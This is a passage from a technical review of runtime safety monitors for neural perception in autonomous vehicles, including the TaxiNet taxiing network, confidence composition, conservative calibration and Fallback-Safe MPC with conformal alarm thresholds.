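Researchers usually compare out-of-distribution detectors by FPR95. The detector gives each image a familiarity score, and the tester sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test images pass. FPR95 is the share of images from a different dataset that also pass. FPR stands for "false positive rate". Ordinary images count as positives here, so a false positive is a missed alarm, meaning an unusual image that the detector accepts.

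FPR95 is measured with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, which in the earlier worked example meant a false alarm every two seconds. In that example, 36 unusual images arrive each hour, so a detector with an FPR95 of 20% would miss about 7 of them.

The result also depends on the second dataset. Cheng and colleagues criticise their own tutorial for using clothing pictures as the only unusual images for a digit classifier, and they see no rigorous method yet for designing and validating such detectors. Pictures of letters would probably be harder to detect than pictures of shoes. Results also varied for the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, which did well under strong noise but badly under medium blur.

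Guérin and colleagues object to the goal of detecting unusual images, because a network can label an unusual image correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. The MNIST pattern monitor with γ = 2 accepted 100 images that the network misclassified, all of them ordinary handwritten digits. A test of how well a monitor detects unusual images would count all 100 as correct acceptances. It would also count rejecting a slightly blurred sign as a success even when the network classifies the sign correctly and the rejection needlessly sends the system to its fallback.

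Detecting errors directly is also hard. In the 2025 study, Gopinath and colleagues learned rules for when CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, correctly tells cars from trucks. They used all 97 photographs that it got wrong and 400 that it got right. The published percentages imply that they held back 149 of these for testing, including 49 errors. The rule for wrong answers flagged 11 images, of which 4 were errors, so it missed 45 of the 49 errors (92%). The rule for right answers matched 69 of the 100 correct images and 34 of the 49 errors. That is 69% of each group, so a match did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

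The test results don't support the study's description of these rules as promising. With 263,168 activations per photograph and only about 350 training photographs, a decision tree could easily find thresholds that separated right from wrong answers by chance.

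## A runway-taxiing network: deriving the assumption the monitor must check

Activation monitors compare an input with recorded ones, but even a close match does not show that the vehicle is safe. Engineers can also derive a check by stating what must never happen to the vehicle and calculating which network outputs would let it happen. Researchers from NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers, takes a camera picture of 360 × 200 pixels, and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. A controller uses these two numbers to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

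Boeing set two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because beyond that angle it would be hard to manoeuvre.

### Analysing the loop without the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use assume-guarantee reasoning, like the Audi study. The Audi engineers chose their assumption by recording activation ranges, whereas here a program computes it. The researchers model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite state machine. They leave out the camera and the network, which nobody can model precisely, and let the estimate take any value at every step, however wrong. The program then works as follows:

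1. It builds every combination of controller state and aircraft state, with one error state for a breach of either property.
2. It also marks as errors the states from which no choice of estimate can prevent a breach.
3. It merges states that a monitor could not tell apart, and treats the merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
4. It deletes the error state. The sequences of estimates that remain form the assumption.

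The result is called the weakest assumption. The paper proves that a network satisfies it if and only if the complete system is safe, provided that the assumption can refer to both the true positions and the estimates. The assumption therefore rules out only unsafe behavior. The verified domain here is a set of output sequences, and the proof requires no information about the network's weights or training data.

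### An example with three positions

The smallest version of the model divides the taxiway into three positions: left (more than 2.7 metres from the line), centre and right. It also has three headings: left (more than about 11.7 degrees), straight and right. TaxiNet can therefore give nine estimates, and the controller responds to each with one of three commands.

| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
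|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

One line of the published controller code conflicts with this table, but the line is probably a misprint, because the table matches both the paper's explanation and the computed assumption.

The next table gives the aircraft's true state after each command. It starts in the centre, heading straight, and can reach seven states.

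| True state | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | No change | Left, heading left | Right, heading right |
| Right, heading right | **Off the taxiway** | Right, straight | **Turned too far** |
| Right, straight | No change | Centre, heading left | **Off the taxiway** |
| Centre, heading left | Left, heading left | **Turned too far** | Centre, straight |
| Left, heading left | **Off the taxiway** | **Turned too far** | Left, straight |
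| Left, straight | No change | **Off the taxiway** | Centre, heading right |
| Centre, heading right | Right, heading right | Centre, straight | **Turned too far** |

The assumption allows any first estimate, even a wrong one, because every command is safe from the centre, where the aircraft starts. Suppose TaxiNet wrongly estimates "left, straight" there. The controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up on the right, heading right. Only a left turn is safe from there, so the assumption allows just three of the nine estimates next: "centre, heading right", "right, straight" and "right, heading right". It forbids a second "left, straight", and it also forbids "centre, straight", which TaxiNet could output forever at the starting point without harm. Whether an estimate is acceptable therefore depends on the ones before it.

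A permitted estimate doesn't have to be correct. When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, "centre, heading right" is wrong but leads to the same left turn as the correct estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues turn each row of the table into a requirement that engineers can test on single images. For example, if the label is "right, heading right", the output must be one of the three estimates above. This is easier to meet than a requirement for the exact answer. They suggest using it in training too, but leave that for future work.

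### What the monitor can observe

These requirements refer to the aircraft's true state. Test images are labeled with that state, but an aircraft on the taxiway has only the camera. A monitor therefore can't check the full version of the assumption unless another sensor supplies the true position.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second version that refers only to the estimates. This version becomes the monitor, a small state machine that moves to a new state after each estimate. A forbidden estimate sends it to an abort state that it cannot leave before the controller acts, so the dangerous command never reaches the wheels.

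A monitor without access to the true position has to be stricter, rejecting an estimate if the resulting command would be unsafe in any state the aircraft might be in. Suppose the aircraft could start on either the left or the right, heading straight. A left turn would be unsafe in one case and a right turn in the other, so the monitor could only ever permit "go straight". With the true position, it could allow a turn towards the centre. In some systems, no assumption about the estimates alone is enough to guarantee safety, and the computed set is empty.

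The taxiing example avoids this loss because its model fixes the starting state and contains no randomness, so each estimate determines a command and each command determines the next state. The monitor has seven states, one for each row of the second table. In effect, it calculates the aircraft's position from the commands so far, a method called dead reckoning. The larger versions follow the same pattern. With 101 positions, the monitor has 301 states (3 × 101 − 2), the model of controller and aircraft has 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds.

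The guarantee depends heavily on the motion model. If a gust of wind pushes the aircraft from the centre to the right, the monitor's state is still "centre, straight". The monitor would then accept the estimate "left, straight", and the controller would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Designers could add drift to the model, but that would make the assumption stricter. A ModelPlex model monitor could detect the gust only if it had a position measurement from a source other than the camera.

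### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

To estimate how often the monitor stops the aircraft, the researchers build a model of TaxiNet's mistakes from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true state led to each estimate. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of them, and TaxiNet estimated "straight" for 4,748, "left" for 2,139 and "right" for 148. When the aircraft is heading straight, the model therefore gives these estimates probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

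PRISM, a tool that computes event probabilities in such models, confirmed that the monitored aircraft never violates either property. It also showed that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The paper gives these probabilities only as curves, but the error rates in its published code imply a 49% chance of a stop within the first ten estimates and an average of 15 estimates before a stop.

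Within the model, every one of these stops is necessary, since every forbidden estimate in the example would cause a breach on the next move. The monitor replaces each breach with a stop, and the number of stops reflects how often TaxiNet is wrong. The model does not cover what happens after a stop.

### Adding a guard on the images

The companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), leaves out the assumption monitor and computes how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. It uses five positions instead of three. It also tests a runtime guard built from rules that the Prophecy tool learned from neuron values in TaxiNet's last layers. Each rule describes images on which TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule with eight conditions matched 755 of 5,554 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all 755.

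If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten discarded images in a row, it aborts or goes to a fail-safe state. The guard discarded 1,983 of the 11,108 images. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published error rates, because the study presents these results as curves.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images the network may use | 100% | 82.1% |
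| Correct position | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within ten commands | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Turns too far within ten commands | 9.6% | 4.5% |

The guard roughly halves the risk, but a 9% chance of a breach within ten commands is still far too high for an aircraft. The guard is also imprecise, as TaxiNet had the right heading on 840 (42%) of the 1,983 discarded images. The absolute figures are a poor guide to the risk for a real aircraft, because they depend on how finely the model divides the taxiway. Without a guard, the chance of a breach within ten commands is 17.5% in the five-position model and 49% in the three-position model.

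The study estimates that the probability of an abort over a short run is on the order of one in a million, assuming that successive images pass the guard independently, each with a probability of 0.821. If failures always persisted, about 18% of attempts to get an image would end in an abort. The model also samples the network's errors anew at each step.

The researchers used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of images. The calculation did not finish within two hours for runs longer than four steps, and even reaching four steps required leaving out every mistake that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never reported "right" on the 398 images taken at the far left, but the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

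### One dataset for all conditions

Every probability above comes from the same 11,108 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that these images are representative, independent samples and that the conditions do not change over time. They call relaxing these assumptions an important task for future research.

In a talk on both studies, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu was asked what happens if the data are not representative. She said the system should be safe "at least in this average case" and suggested an out-of-distribution detector as the guard for unusual inputs. Both answers are limited, since an average can hide dangerous conditions and such detectors have unknown miss rates. The assumption monitor is a better answer because its safety proof uses no images. Only the forecast of how often it stops the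 aircraft depends on the data.

Two years later, some of the same researchers split the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and measured TaxiNet's accuracy on each set (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*). TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark, TaxiNet reported it as centred and heading left 621 times and gave the correct answer 499 times.

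They then computed the probability of a breach over two stretches of 20 steps, for the worst case in which the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model behaves as if the light switched on or off at random at every step. It overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half.

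Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when the order of the conditions is unknown. Suppose that, in every condition, the probability of a breach in one stretch is at most ε for every starting distribution in some set, and that the distribution at the end of the stretch, given no breach, is also in the set. The risk over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever the order of the conditions. With ε = 5%, the bound for ten stretches is about 40%. The method needs an expert to list the conditions and a representative dataset for each, so the bound covers fog only if the expert listed it and someone collected images of it.

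### Later work on the taxiing problem

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds a shield, a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, for TaxiNet and three other systems. The shield uses the network's error rates at runtime, which the 2023 monitor does not. It keeps a set of probability distributions over the aircraft's possible true states and updates the set after each action and estimate. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every distribution in the set. For each error rate, it uses a confidence interval calculated from the number of images instead of a single value such as 0.304. With high probability over the data, the true rates lie in these intervals. When they do, every permitted action meets a stated lower bound on safety for a limited number of steps.

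Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways in which operation can differ from the data. A new controller may bring the aircraft into some positions more often, but the error rate in each position stays the same, so the shield's guarantee still holds. Darkness changes the error rates themselves. The intervals allow for some change, but they come from the same images and are narrow because there are thousands of images, so they would probably not cover a fall in accuracy from 91% to 54%. The version of the shield with the guarantee also does not scale to the largest of their models. Another version needs less computation and does scale, but it lacks the guarantee.

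*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, in place of the aircraft. The robot's network must recognise 15 combinations of position and heading. The researchers adjust the network with conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of states containing the true one with a chosen probability. Scarbro and Mangal note that a new controller can invalidate this kind of guarantee, because the guarantee assumes that states occur in operation in the same proportions as in the data.

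Other researchers keep the network in the analysis and replace the camera with a model. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses a small generative network that produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading. This network and TaxiNet's controller form a single seven-layer network, small enough for a tool to compute every state the aircraft can reach. Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce, so *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares its image model with real images not used in training. It treats emergency braking, not taxiing, as the benchmark that is still open.

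*SAVER* (2024) used sampling to test a taxiing aircraft that starts 5 metres off the centre line, with random noise in every pixel. It could not show that the aircraft would have a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres.

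## A mountain car and an underwater vehicle: estimating whether the assumptions hold

The assumption monitor for TaxiNet can answer yes or no because it checks only the system's own estimates. Many proofs also rest on facts that a vehicle cannot observe, such as the true distance to an obstacle, and a monitor can then give only a probability that the assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such probabilities into one number for the whole proof:

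1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula stating which combinations of them are enough for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds, and adjust the outputs until they agree with observed frequencies.
3. Combine the outputs with a function that suits the formula.

The proof covers the neural network controller and the vehicle's motion together. The verified domain is a set of combinations of starting state, equations of motion and sensor behaviour.

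### Which assumptions the proof needs

The researchers find the verified domain by dividing the possible starting states and model parameters into boxes, discarding those that are unsafe in simulation, and running a verification tool on the rest. The assumption is the set of boxes for which the proof succeeds. Unlike the weakest assumption computed for TaxiNet, it can exclude safe behaviour, because a box is also excluded when the tool runs out of time or its estimates are too coarse.

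The next step is to split the assumption into parts that separate programs can monitor. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor. One learned component detects obstacles in the forward sonar image, another estimates the distance and heading to the pipeline from a side sonar, and a neural network steers. The proof shows that the vehicle neither loses the pipeline nor hits an obstacle, and it depends on these assumptions:

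| | Assumption | Needed when an obstacle is detected | Needed when none is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The true state is in the verified region | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | The vehicle moves as the model predicts | Yes | Yes |
| A3 | The error in the obstacle's distance is bounded | Yes | No |
| A4 | The errors in distance and heading to the pipeline are bounded | Yes | Yes |
| A5 | The detector misses no obstacle | No | Yes |
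| A6 | The detector reports no obstacle that isn't there | Yes | No |

The formula printed in the paper swaps A5 and A6. The table instead follows the paper's explanation that a missed obstacle can't be the problem when the detector has just reported one.

Leaving out irrelevant assumptions improves availability. If each of the six assumptions holds independently with probability 0.95, all six hold with probability 0.74. The four that matter when the detector reports nothing all hold with probability 0.81.

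If nobody lists an assumption, no monitor checks it, so its failure doesn't change the combined probability. In *CAREER*, a research project on this problem, Ruchkin writes that engineers struggle to understand and formalise assumptions about systems with black-box learned components.

### Measuring how wrong a probability is

A monitor M for an assumption A is calibrated if its outputs agree with observed frequencies, so that A holds on 80% of the occasions on which M outputs 0.8. The 2022 paper measures departures from this in two main ways. Expected calibration error is the average gap between output and frequency, in either direction:

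ECE(M, A) = E[ |Pr(A | M) − M| ]

Conservative calibration error, which the paper introduces, is the largest gap on the overconfident side:

CCE(M, A) = max over p of [ p − Pr(A | M = p) ]

A monitor with a CCE of zero or less never overstates the probability. In this invented example, the two measures give very different impressions of one monitor:

| Monitor's output | Share of occasions | How often A holds | Overconfidence |
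|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 92% | −0.02 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 65% | −0.05 |

The ECE is only 0.04 because the monitor rarely outputs 0.95. The CCE is 0.40, and the overconfidence occurs at the output an operator would trust most. Ruchkin and colleagues justify the one-sided measure by arguing that false alarms are safe and missed alarms are not. This argument again assumes a safe fallback.

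A conservative monitor directly bounds missed alarms. If the network may act only when the monitor's output is at least 0.95, A fails on at most 5% of the accepted occasions. This bound needs no separate estimate of how often unusual inputs arrive, because the calibration data already reflect that frequency. If A fails more often in operation than it did in those data, the monitor may become overconfident.

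Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If A holds 90% of the time, a monitor that always outputs 0.9 has an ECE and a CCE of zero, but it can't distinguish the times when A holds from the times when it doesn't.

### From the assumptions to safety

The monitors estimate whether the assumptions hold, but the operator wants to know whether the vehicle will stay safe. Let φ stand for "this run is safe" and A for the complete assumption. The proof establishes that φ is true whenever A is, so

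Pr(φ | M) = Pr(A | M) + Pr(φ and not A | M)

The last term can't be negative, so a run is at least as likely to be safe as it is to satisfy the assumptions. A monitor's overconfidence about safety is therefore never greater than its overconfidence about the assumptions (CCE(M, φ) ≤ CCE(M, A)). Because the proof is sound, any bound on the conservative error for the assumptions also holds for safety, however often a vehicle survives a broken assumption.

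The expected error also counts excessive caution, so there the last term matters. A monitor that reports a 20% chance that the assumptions hold is a poor predictor of safety if most vehicles survive without them. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore require that violations usually end in failure. They use three quantities:

- e1 is the probability that a run is safe when the model can't produce it at all.
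- e2 is the probability that a run is safe when the model can produce it, but only outside the assumptions.
- e3 is the expected calibration error of the combined monitor with respect to the assumptions.

Their end-to-end result is that ECE(M, φ) ≤ e1 + e2 + e3.

This bound is loose. A run outside the assumptions falls under either e1 or e2, never both, so the larger of the two could replace their sum. The bound also ignores how rare such runs are. Suppose the assumptions fail in 10% of runs, and half of the runs in each case are safe anyway. With a perfectly calibrated monitor, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, which every monitor satisfies, while the actual error is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

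Making e1 and e2 small makes a proof harder to get. A model that covers nearly every way of staying safe has more parameters and is harder to verify. A proof that assumes noiseless sensors may be easy, but its monitor would reject almost everything, as a ModelPlex monitor without error intervals would. The researchers began with small models they could verify and extended them step by step.

### The product rule

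When safety depends on both A1 and A2 holding, the simplest way to combine two monitors is to multiply their outputs. If M1 gives 0.9 and M2 gives 0.8, the combined probability is 0.72. Out of 1,000 such occasions, A1 holds on 900, and A2 holds on 80% of those, or 720.

This calculation is exact under two conditions. First, given either monitor's output, the other monitor's output must add no information about the first monitor's assumption. Second, given both outputs, learning that one assumption fails must not change the probability that the other fails. Ruchkin and colleagues assume conditional independence of this kind.

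The paper also considers a weighted average. With equal weights it gives 0.85 here, which is too high if both outputs are accurate, because two assumptions can't both hold more often than the less likely one does. The paper bounds the expected error of both the product and the weighted average, but the overconfidence of only the product. It also tests functions that learn how to combine the outputs, which need data recording the outputs and whether each assumption held.

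Even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated, the paper's worst-case bound allows the product of their outputs to be overconfident by up to 0.25. If the network may act whenever the product is 0.95 or more, the assumptions could then fail on up to 30% of accepted occasions, which would make the product almost useless as a safety check.

A rough argument leads to the same figure and shows why it is loose. Suppose we know only that the product of the outputs is p. Neither output exceeds 1, so each must be at least p, and each assumption therefore holds with probability at least p. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability at least p². The product can then be too high by at most p − p², which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. But this worst case requires both outputs to be 0.5, which would make their product 0.25, not 0.5. Under the two conditions above, the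 product of calibrated outputs has no error.

### What the experiments found

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. One was the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine can't drive straight up a hill and has to roll back and forth to gain speed. The other was an underwater vehicle like the one described above.

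They built their monitors from existing techniques. To check assumptions about the state and the sensor noise, they used Monte Carlo and particle filtering. A particle filter keeps many guesses about the current state and gives more weight to those that fit the latest measurements. The share of the weight inside the verified region estimates the probability that the vehicle is there. To check assumptions about the model, they tested whether the observed motion was consistent with the assumed equations.

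On the mountain car, they compared how well the product and each of the two monitors alone predicted safety. The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor of safety | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Product of both monitors | 0.129 | 0.784 |
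| One monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.699 |
| The other monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.674 |

Multiplying the two monitors' estimates halves the expected error, which makes sense because each monitor covers only one assumption. If A2 often fails, even a monitor that is perfectly calibrated for A1 overstates the chance that the proof applies.

The output still differs from the true frequency of safety by an average of 0.129, or about 13 percentage points, which is too much to use it directly as a probability in a safety argument. The product also ranks an unsafe case above a safe one in about 22% of pairs, compared with 30% and 33% for the single monitors. That error rate may be acceptable for an early warning, but not for the only trigger for a fallback.

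The methods ranked in the same order on the underwater vehicle. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual monitors and predicted safety violations. In both studies, the learned functions did better than the simpler ones when there was data linking the monitors to the assumptions, and the researchers could tune the combination to be more cautious.

### When one cause breaks two assumptions

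The independence conditions are easily violated. In the 2021 paper, a blurry sonar image, caused by murky water or sensor noise, can make the obstacle detector miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there, and its distance estimate is likely to be meaningless too. The paper concludes that assumptions about the same component are almost always correlated.

A shared cause of failure can make the product too cautious rather than overconfident. Suppose murky water occurs on 10% of occasions and always breaks both A1 and A2, which otherwise hold. If neither monitor can detect the murkiness, the best each can do is always output 0.9. The product is then 0.81, but both assumptions hold on 90% of occasions because their failures coincide.

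The result is much worse when only one monitor detects the cause. Suppose that murk always breaks A1 but breaks A2 only half the time, and that only M2 can detect murk. M1 then always outputs 0.9, and M2 outputs 1 in clear water and 0.5 in murk. Both are perfectly calibrated. In murky water the product is 0.45, although A1 is false and the proof doesn't apply. The overconfidence of 0.45 exceeds the 0.25 bound, which is possible because M2's output carries information about A1 that M1's output doesn't.

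Shared causes of failure are also dangerous when either of two assumptions is enough for safety, as with two redundant sensors. If each sensor works with probability 0.9 and they fail independently, at least one works with probability 0.99. If the same murky water disables both, that probability falls to 0.9, and the chance of losing both rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

The 2021 paper's remedy is to build one probabilistic model for each component, such as a Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain quantities depend on each other. The model can then give the probability that all the component's assumptions hold together. Separate models don't account for a cause that affects several components, such as murky water that degrades both sonars. Ruchkin and colleagues' 2022 paper mentions copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on one another, as a way to model this dependence between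 components.

It is difficult to learn from data how strongly the assumptions' failures depend on each other, because joint failures are rare. If two assumptions each fail on 1% of occasions and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10,000 occasions. To tell whether the true rate is three times as high, a team needs tens of thousands of independent occasions. Simulation can supply that many, but they will show the dependence only if the simulation reproduces the shared cause of the failures.

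### Estimating the chance of safety directly

Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, do not use the separate assumptions or their formula. Before operation, they divide the system's states into small intervals and build a model that contains every transition the physics allows. They add the state estimator's errors, measured in simulation. For every interval and control command, a model checker computes the lowest probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps, and they store the results in a table. At runtime, the monitor looks up the stored value for each state the system might be in and averages these values, weighted by each state's estimated probability.

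Their test system has two water tanks that drain constantly and one pipe that can fill only one tank at a time. The sensors are noisy and sometimes report an empty or a full tank at random. The table covers 51,005 starting situations and took about 24 hours to compute. A tank ran dry or overflowed in 74 of 500 simulated runs of 50 steps each. The researchers compared three versions of the monitor, including one that receives the true water levels, which no real system would have. The overconfident part of the error counts only the groups of estimates in which the monitor overestimated safety.

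| What the monitor uses | Expected calibration error | Overconfident part | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the estimated levels | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.828 |
| All possible levels with their probabilities | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.867 |
| True levels | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.870 |

These errors are far smaller than the mountain car's, but the system is simpler and its state estimator uses the correct equations. The overconfident part is an average, unlike the CCE, so it can be small even when a few errors are large. A value of 0.0009 could mean that 1% of the estimates were too high by 0.09.

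Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the version using all possible levels never overstates safety if the model is conservative and the state estimator is calibrated. They acknowledge that they can't prove the model is conservative, because the estimator's errors come from simulations that show average behaviour. As evidence that it is, they cite the small overconfident part for the true levels, which is 0.0046 and would be zero for a fully conservative model.

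The second condition is too weak as the paper defines it. The definition requires only that a state to which the estimator gives a probability of 0.5 is the true state half the time. Suppose there are three states, X, Y and Z, and the chance of staying safe is 100% from X, 40% from Y and 0% from Z. In three equally common situations, the estimator gives two states a probability of 0.5 each:

| States the estimator considers | True state | Monitor's estimate of safety | Actual chance of safety |
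|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | 70% | 100% |
| Y and Z | Y | 20% | 40% |
| Z and X | Z | 50% | 0% |

Each state gets 0.5 in two situations and is the true state in one of them, so the estimator meets the definition. But in the last row, the monitor reports a 50% chance of safety when failure is certain. The proof works if the estimator's probabilities are correct for all states jointly, given the monitor's output. This requirement is stronger than the definition, and the paper's measured calibration error of 0.00656 for single water levels doesn't test it.

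Both methods need a model of how the system moves. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) addresses vehicles controlled from camera images when no model of the motion or the camera is available, and predicts a calibrated chance of safety from the images. In 2026, Ruchkin's TEA Lab at the University of Florida announced a preprint on predicting safety from several anomaly scores at once. Such predictors can give useful warnings, but they come without a proof, so only their calibration supports the probabilities they report. If conditions change, they have no equivalent of the inequality that kept overconfidence about safety below overconfidence about the assumptions.

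## A taxiing aircraft with a fallback: bounding the missed alarms

The assumption monitor for TaxiNet can stop an aircraft, but its safety proof does not cover what happens after the stop. Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone of Stanford University design the controller, the monitor and the fallback together in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, and they bound the probability that a whole run goes wrong. Their main test also uses a taxiing aircraft, in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A network trained only on images from clear mornings estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In each of 20 simulated runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft left the runway.

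### A plan that does not need the camera

The design builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which the computer plans the next few seconds at every step, carries out the first command, and then plans again from the new position. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans each time. The normal plan uses the camera estimates. The fallback plan uses only measurements that are still available when the network fails, which for this aircraft means its speed. The fallback plan has to end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle stays safe without perception. For the aircraft, these are the states in which it stands still on the runway, so the fallback is to brake.

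The designers choose how much error in the network's estimates the controller must tolerate, here 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. The controller works out everywhere the aircraft could go during the fallback plan, for every error within that limit and every disturbance within a known range. It accepts the plan only if all those positions are on the runway. The fallback plan must also start with the same command as the main plan. The fallback plan from one step therefore still works if an alarm comes at the next, and the aircraft can brake even if its exact position is unknown.

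Sinha and colleagues prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, before or after the alarm, if the estimation error stays within the limit at every step until the alarm. The verified domain is the set of estimates whose error is within the limit. A wider limit makes the controller drive more cautiously all the time, and a narrower one makes it switch to the fallback more often.

A drone simulation shows why the fallback plan has to exist before the failure. The drone must fly across a road and can land on either side but not on the road. A controller that looked for a landing spot only after the camera failed landed on the road. The Fallback-Safe controller slowed before the road and crossed after it had found a plan for landing on the far side.

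The theorem also requires the remaining measurements to be exact and the disturbances to stay within the assumed range. For nonlinear systems, the paper gives only an approximate controller, which checks a sample of disturbances instead of all of them. When the theorem's conditions hold, the fallback never fails, so the second term of the earlier risk formula is zero and the remaining risk comes from missed alarms.

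The monitor cannot measure the error, so it uses an out-of-distribution score. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on the clear-morning images. A worse reconstruction gives a higher score. They assume nothing about how well the score tracks the error, so the bound on missed alarms depends on where they set the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold by rank

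Conformal prediction sets such thresholds by ranking past scores. Suppose engineers have 99 images on which the network's error exceeded the limit, each with its score, and a hundredth such image arrives. If the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the fifth-lowest of the 99 old scores therefore has a 5% chance of missing the new fault.

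This holds for any score, and the quality of the score affects only the number of false alarms. If the score were pure noise, the monitor would still miss only 5% of faults, but it would also reject about 95% of good images.

Sinha and colleagues took the method from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to driver warnings and robotic grasping. It needs only about 1/ε examples of danger for a miss rate of ε. A conventional test needs more. A system that misses 5% of dangers still catches 30 in a row about 21% of the time, so showing a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 in a row.

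The 5% bound applies to the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound for the set they did collect. With 99 scores, about one calibration set in twenty produces a threshold with a true miss rate above 9%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the engineers would have to set the threshold at the second-lowest score and accept more false alarms.

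The guarantee also allows misses to cluster. The probability of missing any one dangerous situation is low, but one miss may make the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. On two driving datasets, they found that misses were not highly correlated.

### From one image to a whole run

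A threshold that limits misses on a single image isn't enough for a taxiing aircraft, which checks a new image at every step of a run. Successive images are correlated, so a 5% chance of a miss on each image doesn't determine the chance of a miss during the run.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem because their safety theorem needs an alarm no later than the first step at which the error exceeds the limit. They therefore take a single score from each calibration run, at that first faulty step. The runs are independent, so these scores are exchangeable even though the images within a run are not. In operation, an alarm before the first faulty step may be unnecessary but can't cause a miss, so the monitor can miss the fault only if the score at that step is below the threshold.

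The resulting bound is

P(missed alarm, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV(P, P′)

- δ is the miss rate the designers are willing to tolerate.
- |A| is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. Runs without one contribute no score.
- TV(P, P′) is the total variation distance, which measures how far the faults in operation differ from those in calibration.

With δ = 0.05, 99 calibration runs containing a fault, and no change in conditions, the bound is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.06. The ranking argument gives exactly 0.05 here. The extra 0.01 allows for rounding when δ does not correspond to a whole number of places. With 33 scores, for example, 5% of the 34 places is 1.7, so the monitor must use two, and its miss rate is 2/34, or 5.9%.

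To guarantee 5% in total, the designers would set δ to 0.04. They need at least 20 recorded faults, because with 19 or fewer the monitor would have to raise an alarm on every image to meet the guarantee. For the same reason, a guarantee of one in a million would need about a million recorded faults.

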